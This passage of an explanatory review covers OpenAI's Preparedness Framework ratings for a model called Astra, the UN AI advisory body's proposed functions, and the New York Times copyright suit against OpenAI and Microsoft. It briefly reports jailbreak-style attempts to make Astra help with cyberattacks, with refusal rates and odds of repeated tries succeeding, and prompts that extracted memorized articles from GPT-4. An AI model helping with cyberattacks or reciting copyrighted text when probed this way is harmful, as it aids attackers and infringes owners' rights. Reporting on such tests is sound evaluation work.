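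The wording of the threshold may have mattered here. In the beta, a model could reach critical by being able to exploit flaws across "all software projects", which Mowshowitz had called too demanding. Version 2 requires this only for "many" well-defended critical systems. Astra's browser and operating-system results would not have met the beta's standard, though it might still have qualified under the beta's other criterion, planning attacks when given only a goal.

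Version 2 called for a halt to development until OpenAI had specified safeguards for Critical models. OpenAI slowed down, at considerable cost, but it continued smaller training runs under stricter controls and restarted the large run on 28 August, before announcing the final rating. It could argue that it followed its own rule because the new controls were the required safeguards. An outsider would find that hard to check, because OpenAI was still writing the standard during the month it was meeting it.

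The evidence on release is mixed too. In a set of attempts to trick it into helping with cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 59% chance (1 − 0.915¹⁰) of getting through at least once. But OpenAI has other safeguards besides refusals: it scans conversations for abuse, treats suspicious accounts more strictly and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the most advanced cybersecurity functions.

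High and Critical ratings have since become normal. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra and its sibling Sol were both rated Critical in cybersecurity and High in biology and chemistry, and that Astra was also rated High in self-improvement. OpenAI had told reporters in August that it was rewriting the framework now that models were reaching levels it had imagined in 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It apparently hadn't published a third version by early December. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July, but OpenAI maintains that the team still exists, according to Constantin's *OpenAI preparedness team* (2026).

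### What the law now requires

Some of what OpenAI did voluntarily in 2023 is now compulsory. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The EU's Code of Practice has much the same requirements for companies that sign its safety chapter, including OpenAI. On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document to address both, and kept the Preparedness Framework as its own policy.

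That document, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, covers smaller disasters than version 2 of the Preparedness Framework does. Its threshold is more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from one incident, compared with thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also brings back persuasion as a risk, using the EU code's term, "harmful manipulation". OpenAI has defined three tiers of capability for each of the other risks, but it calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and still prefers to watch for misuse after release. The laws have made it riskier for a company to ignore its published framework, but they leave the company a good deal of freedom over where to set the thresholds.

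### The UN's seven functions

Unlike OpenAI, which could write rules for the models it controlled, the UN's advisory body had no control over anyone's models. Secretary-General António Guterres had appointed its 39 members in October 2023 from governments, companies, universities and civil society. Some of them were also involved in the month's other events. One co-chair, Carme Artigas, led the AI Act negotiations for the Council of the EU. The other, James Manyika, was a senior vice president at Google, and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer, was a member. The body produced its interim report in about eight weeks.

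The UN AI Advisory Body's *Governing AI for Humanity* (2023) focuses more on fairness than OpenAI's draft does. The body argued that a few companies in a few countries were developing AI and collecting most of the rewards, while many countries, mainly poorer ones, had been largely absent from talks about governing it. More than 2.6 billion people still had no internet access. The body warned that even if AI did only good, the benefits might go to "a club of the rich".

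They proposed five principles. Governance should include everyone and benefit everyone, and it should serve the public interest. It should develop together with rules on data, involve all countries and many kinds of organization, and rest on the UN Charter, human rights law and the UN's development goals. They then listed seven functions that international institutions should perform:

1. Assess regularly where AI is heading and what it will mean.
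2. Make different countries' rules work together, under a global framework that the UN endorses.
3. Develop common standards for safety and risk management.
4. Help countries use AI for economic and social benefit.
5. Share talent, computing power and data across borders.
6. Monitor risks, report incidents and coordinate the response to emergencies.
7. Hold countries and companies to agreed norms.

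The listed functions run roughly from studying AI to enforcing rules about it, and they get politically harder in that order. The first needs little more than scientists and a budget, while the last would require governments to let an outside body judge them and the companies they protect.

The members named no institution to do any of this. They wrote of "an institution or a network of institutions" and left the choice for their final report, reasoning that they should decide what needs doing before deciding who does it. That is sensible, and it probably helped people from rival countries agree on a text so quickly. But it made the draft hard to criticize or use, because people who favour monitoring risks may object once they learn who will inspect whose data centres.

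### From the interim report to a scientific panel

The final report of September 2024 was more specific. It examined seven international AI initiatives outside the UN and found that only seven countries had joined all of them, while 118 had joined none. It recommended a scientific panel, a regular policy dialogue between governments, an exchange for technical standards, a network for training officials, a fund for poorer countries, a framework for data and a small AI office within the UN. It also considered an international AI agency with powers of inspection and enforcement, which were at the top of the interim report's list, but didn't recommend one yet.

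Within days, governments included the panel and the dialogue in an agreement called the Global Digital Compact. The General Assembly established both in August 2025. The panel's 40 experts serve as individuals, not as government representatives. They must publish a yearly summary of the evidence on AI's opportunities, risks and effects, without telling governments what to do. The dialogue gives governments and others a place to discuss that evidence. The Assembly scheduled the first meeting for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027.

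The United States, home to most of the leading developers, opposed the project. It told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralized international control of AI. In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with only the US and Paraguay voting against. The American objection applies more to the seventh function than to the panel, which can't give anyone orders. The panel also can't make companies share their test results, so for models such as Astra its experts depend largely on what developers choose to publish or must disclose by law.

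## The New York Times lawsuit against OpenAI and Microsoft

On 27 December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and its largest investor, Microsoft, in federal court in Manhattan. The newspaper accused them of copying millions of its articles to train AI models and build products that compete with it.

Before suing, the newspaper had negotiated with both companies for months to try to reach a paid agreement. OpenAI said that the talks still seemed constructive on 19 December, and that it learned of the lawsuit by reading about it in the Times.

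On 13 December, shortly before the Times sued, Axel Springer, the German owner of Politico, Business Insider and Bild, licensed its journalism to OpenAI. The deal let ChatGPT summarize the publisher's articles, including some behind a paywall, with a credit and a link, and let OpenAI train on them. Press reports put the price at tens of millions of euros over three years. The deal would matter in court because it suggested that publishers could charge for the kind of use OpenAI had been making of Times articles without paying.

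### The complaint

In its *Complaint* (2023), The New York Times alleged that the companies had copied its work in three ways. They put its articles into training datasets. The trained models contained copies, since they could recite long passages. The chatbots also copied articles when they searched the web to answer a question. Even a short answer of this kind could cost the Times money. Its review site, Wirecutter, earns a commission when readers click through to a shop, and a chatbot could pass on the recommendation without the link.

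The Times also alleged that the chatbots attributed false statements to it. One OpenAI model cited a Times article linking orange juice to a type of cancer, but the paper had never published such an article.

The lawyers turned all this into seven counts:

1. Direct copyright infringement, by both companies.
2. Vicarious infringement, which means profiting from infringement that one has the power to stop.
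3. Contributory infringement by Microsoft, for helping OpenAI to copy.
4. Contributory infringement by both companies, for helping users to infringe.
5. Removal of copyright information, such as bylines and notices, from the articles.
6. Unfair competition by misappropriation, for taking the results of the paper's reporting.
7. Trademark dilution, for putting the Times's name on poor or false answers.

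The Times asked for "billions of dollars" in damages and an order to stop the copying. It also asked the court to have all GPT models and training datasets containing its work destroyed.

### The evidence in 2023

OpenAI had not published a list of the articles it used, so the Times relied on what was known about the datasets. The largest was Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of billions of web pages. The Times counted at least 16 million unique records of its own content in the archive. Each record is a saved page, not necessarily a separate article, and OpenAI filtered the archive before using it.

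WebText2 was much smaller, but OpenAI used it more intensively. It consisted of web pages that users of the forum Reddit had linked to and upvoted. According to OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3, it held 19 billion of the 499 billion pieces of text available for training, or 3.8%. But OpenAI drew 22% of the training mix from it:

22% ÷ 3.8% ≈ 5.8

So OpenAI trained the model on WebText2 almost six times as often as it would have if it had sampled every dataset in proportion to its size. It did this because it considered the text higher quality. The Times argued that this showed the value of its journalism, as its website was one of the dataset's biggest sources.

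That is only partly convincing. OpenAI gave the extra weight to everything in WebText2, and the Times accounted for 1.23% of the sources in a public re-creation of it. If its share of the text was similar, Times articles made up about 0.3% of GPT-3's training mix (1.23% of 22%). OpenAI evidently valued the kind of page that people recommend to each other, but the figures don't show that it needed the Times in particular. They also cover only GPT-3, and OpenAI had published nothing comparable for GPT-4.

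In Exhibit J, an attachment to the complaint, The New York Times (2023) listed 100 articles that GPT-4 had partly reproduced. The testers gave the model the beginning of an article and let it continue. Some prompts were several paragraphs long, but one was only the first seven words of a 2020 investigation of the facial recognition company Clearview AI. From those seven words, GPT-4 reproduced several paragraphs of the original almost word for word.

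This is memorization, which means the model has stored training text in a form that lets it reproduce long passages. If other websites have reposted an article many times, the small adjustments from each round of training can add up until the exact wording is the most likely continuation. The errors in Exhibit J fit this explanation. When reproducing an article about giant hornets, GPT-4 followed the original for several paragraphs but then described a meeting of scientists instead of a man who found a hornet on his porch, a mistake that a program looking up the article would not make.

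### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI replied in a blog post on 8 January 2024. It argued that training on public web pages is fair use, and pointed out that it let publishers opt out. It called the reproduction of articles "a rare bug" that it was working to eliminate. It also accused the Times of manipulating prompts, often by including long excerpts of articles, and of choosing old articles that had spread across many websites. In a later court filing, OpenAI said the Times had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get the reproductions.

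The objection about long excerpts is fair for many of the examples, though not for the seven-word one. The number of attempts matters more, because Exhibit J includes no failures and so can't show how often GPT-4 recites an article. The exhibit shows that the model had stored at least parts of these hundred articles, however hard they were to extract. That supports the claim that the model itself contains copies, which is the basis for asking a court to order its destruction.

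### Which claims survived

In April 2025, Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead, including those over infringement by users. He dismissed the unfair-competition claim and narrowed the claims over removed copyright information.

Stein also found that ChatGPT's summaries of certain news articles were not similar enough to the originals to infringe, according to Loeb & Loeb's *In re OpenAI Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation* (2025). That ruling helps OpenAI a good deal. Copyright protects the way a reporter tells a story, but anyone may repeat the facts. In October 2025, Stein allowed book authors to pursue similar claims over ChatGPT's outputs. Novelists have an easier argument because they made up their plots and characters.

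Hendrix (2026) explains in *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* that a judicial panel combined a dozen similar cases and sent them to Stein in the same month as his first ruling. The Times now shares its case with the Daily News and its sister papers, the technology publisher Ziff Davis, the Center for Investigative Reporting and The Intercept, while the Authors Guild leads the book authors. The court dismissed further claims in August 2026. Rijo (2026) reports in *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* that OpenAI's own page on the lawsuit lists two orders from that year narrowing the claims.

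### The 20 million conversations

The publishers asked for 120 million ChatGPT conversations to find out how often it reproduces articles for its users. OpenAI offered 20 million, then proposed to hand over only those that matched a keyword search, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Ordered to Hand Over 20M ChatGPT Logs*. In November 2025 Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles disputes over evidence, ordered OpenAI to produce all 20 million with identifying details removed. OpenAI objected in its *Memorandum of Law* (2025) that more than 99.99% of the chats had nothing to do with the case, but Stein upheld the order. In March 2026 Wang added 88 million older chats to the order, from before OpenAI installed a filter against reproducing protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026).

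OpenAI used the conversations it had tried to withhold as its best evidence. In its *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), filed on 4 September, OpenAI reported that its expert had found 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, a rate of 0.00012%. OpenAI said that experts for the Times and the Daily News found almost the same rate, 0.00011%, and that the longest passages the publishers' side identified were 29 and 43 words.

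The publishers' main answer is that the sample can't be trusted. They had challenged it in July, two months before OpenAI filed the figure. Writing jointly as News Plaintiffs (2026), they alleged that OpenAI had deleted billions of conversations or compressed them into an unsearchable form, replaced millions of the chats they requested, and blacked out so much of the rest that it was unusable. They asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample and to find that complete records would have shown "substantial and systematic" reproduction. An OpenAI spokesman called the allegations "blatantly false" in AsiaOne's *News outlets urge a judge to sanction OpenAI* (2026).

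If OpenAI did delete evidence, that is a good reason to punish it. The deletions distort the count only if the missing chats contained more copied text than the surviving ones, and nobody can now check that. The law firm Anderson Kill points out that the sample also leaves out temporary chats and business customers.

The percentage may understate the problem, since most people aren't asking ChatGPT about the news. At OpenAI's rate, a billion conversations would contain about 1,200 reproductions, and ChatGPT has had many billions. But a 43-word passage is a couple of sentences and won't replace a newspaper subscription. The chats are therefore good evidence that readers rarely get articles this way, though they don't refute Exhibit J, which concerns what the model has stored.

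Both sides also tried to make the models reproduce articles. According to OpenAI, the publishers' experts used more than 250 million prompts and got partial text from under 2.6% of the articles, recovering less than 4.4% of each on average. With 10.8 million works in dispute, that could still be up to about 280,000 articles.

### The motions of September 2026

On 4 September OpenAI, Microsoft and the publishers all asked for summary judgment, a ruling that decides claims without a trial when there is no real dispute about the decisive facts. The publishers want Stein to find that OpenAI and Microsoft infringed and to reject the companies' fair-use defence.

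The publishers are asking the judge to rule now on only some of the articles. PPC Land's *OpenAI and Microsoft ask judge to end 10.8 million article copyright case* describes how Times and Daily News articles would qualify. At least 80% of an article's three-word sequences must appear in the companies' copy, and the two texts must share 16 consecutive words. A jury would decide about the remaining articles. The publishers have held back their claims about ChatGPT's own answers until the court decides whether to punish OpenAI over the missing evidence.

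They also found that OpenAI had obtained a research collection of more than 1.8 million Times articles from 1987 to 2007, under a licence that allowed only non-commercial use. OpenAI therefore can't say it picked up this dataset from the open web. It denies using the collection to fine-tune GPT-3, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026).

The damages could vary by billions of dollars depending on what counts as one work. The publishers want an award for each article, which OpenAI disputes. The lowest standard award under US law is $750 per work. The Times is suing over 6,030,928 articles, so the minimum would be about $4.5 billion if it won on all of them. If each daily issue counted as one work instead, the minimum for the roughly 35,000 issues from 1928 to 2024 would be about $26 million.

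### The four fair-use factors

Fair use is the US rule that permits some unlicensed copying. Judges weigh four factors: the purpose of the use, the nature of the original, the amount copied and the effect on the original's market.

Two federal judges in San Francisco applied them to AI training in June 2025. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, William Alsup ruled that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated books was not. Anthropic later settled with the authors for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the 13 authors who sued had offered too little evidence of harm. Neither decision binds Stein, who must follow the Supreme Court and the appeals court for his region, the Second Circuit.

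OpenAI argues that its purpose was different from the newspapers', because they write articles for people to read, while it used the articles to teach a program how language works. Alsup called this kind of use "among the most transformative many of us will see in our lifetimes". The publishers reply that a chatbot which answers questions about the news has the same purpose as a newspaper. They rely on a 2023 decision in which the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation and required a good justification for a commercial copy that shares the original's purpose. They also say the companies' own experts admit that the models didn't need news articles to learn general skills (summarized in PayAuthors, *News publishers ask the court to deny OpenAI and Microsoft summary judgment*, 2026).

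OpenAI has the better argument on training, because the same training also lets a model write code or translate a letter. Its argument is weaker on web search, where ChatGPT fetches a current article to tell someone what is in it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, made the same distinction, telling the court that training was probably fair use but that fetching web pages and reproducing them in answers probably was not.

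OpenAI has a second defence for web search. It announced in March 2023 how websites could block its browsing program, and the Times took nearly a year to do so, which OpenAI treats as permission. The publishers answer that copyright is not an opt-out system. (The EU's opt-out rule for text mining has no equivalent in US statutes.)

The nature of the work somewhat favours OpenAI, because copyright protects factual writing less than fiction. OpenAI chose easy examples, including sports results from 1941 and a television schedule for the 1976 Winter Olympics, but the Times also publishes investigations, essays and restaurant reviews. Judges seldom give this factor much weight.

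The companies copied whole articles, which normally counts against fair use. In response, OpenAI cites the Google Books case. In 2015 the Second Circuit allowed Google to scan entire books for a search engine, because it focused on how much of each book the public could see. Researchers in that case had extracted 16% of a book, well above the 4.4% that the publishers' experts recovered. This is a strong precedent for OpenAI, although Google was helping people find books, whereas ChatGPT can make it unnecessary to go to the original source.

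The case is closest on the fourth factor, market harm. OpenAI's economist found that people who started using ChatGPT didn't visit the publishers' websites less. The Times has also passed 12 million subscribers and earns more than before. But a growing business can still have lost sales, and the publishers argue that the companies must prove the absence of harm. They cite Microsoft's records, in which its Copilot chatbot sent fewer people to their sites than its ordinary search engine did.

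Lost licence fees are harder to count as harm, because any unlicensed use deprives the owner of a fee. If that alone counted, no fair-use defence could succeed, so courts ask whether a real market for the licences exists. The Copyright Alliance (2026), which represents copyright owners, argues that one does, and deals like Axel Springer's support its argument. The law professor Matthew Sag disagrees. In *Brief of Amicus Curiae Professor Matthew Sag* (Sag, 2026), he argues that a company may pay for access to articles, or to avoid being sued, without needing permission to train. The Axel Springer deal partly fits this description, since it covers summaries of paywalled articles as well as training. Alsup and Chhabria both refused to count lost training fees.

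### Can too much competition be a harm?

The two California judges disagreed about an issue that matters more to newspapers, which is competition from chatbot articles that don't copy anyone's sentences. The publishers calculate that generating a million news-style articles of 500 words each would cost about $6,800 at OpenAI's prices, or less than a cent per article. They cite Prism News, which they describe as running 200 AI-generated publications with four employees.

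Alsup thought copyright law offers no protection against this. He compared it to teaching schoolchildren to write well, which also leads to more competing books. Chhabria rejected the comparison because teaching schoolchildren doesn't let one person produce countless competing works in a fraction of the usual time. He thought such "market dilution" could often make training illegal, and ruled for Meta only because the authors suing it had barely tried to prove dilution. The publishers quote his suggestion that news may be especially vulnerable. According to Axios' *Historic NYT v. OpenAI copyright battle heats up* (2026), the Times argues that its case differs from both California cases because the authors in those cases hadn't shown that AI outputs competed with their work.

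Chhabria was right that scale matters, but dilution is hard to fit into copyright law, which gives each owner rights in particular works. Sag calls the harm speculative and collective, and thinks individual rights are a poor way to deal with it. OpenAI points out that over 95% of the Times articles in the case predate its founding in 2015, and two-thirds predate 1981. Large amounts of cheap local news in 2026 will hardly reduce demand for articles that old.

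The publishers also have trouble showing that the copying caused market dilution. They argue under the first factor that the models didn't need news articles to learn general skills. If so, a model trained without those articles could have flooded the market too. The publishers have a partial answer. Under the fourth factor, courts consider what would happen if everyone copied in the same way, and a model trained without any unlicensed text might write much worse. The publishers have offered far more evidence of dilution than the authors who sued Meta did, but Stein would have to extend the law to accept it.

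### Waiting for a ruling

The US Justice Department sided with OpenAI in a brief filed on 3 September, arguing that the public benefit of training outweighs any competitive harm to publishers. The brief doesn't bind Stein, and the Trump administration has tied its economic plans to the success of AI companies. The publishers filed their opposition to the companies' motions on 23 October.

On 6 November Stein accepted 56 briefs from outsiders. News organizations, music publishers and the Hollywood writers' and actors' unions supported the plaintiffs. Technology trade groups supported the companies, as did some groups outside the industry, including library associations and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group.

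Stein had not ruled by early December 2026. In the authors' case, the two sides had finished their written arguments by 24 November and the court still had to schedule a hearing, according to The Authors Guild's *Fair Use Goes to the Judge* (2026). Stein's decision will be the first in the Second Circuit on whether AI training is fair use, and the first anywhere on news publishers' claims, as Sag notes in *My amicus brief in the OpenAI/Microsoft generative AI copyright litigation*. Any claims he leaves open could go to trial in 2027.
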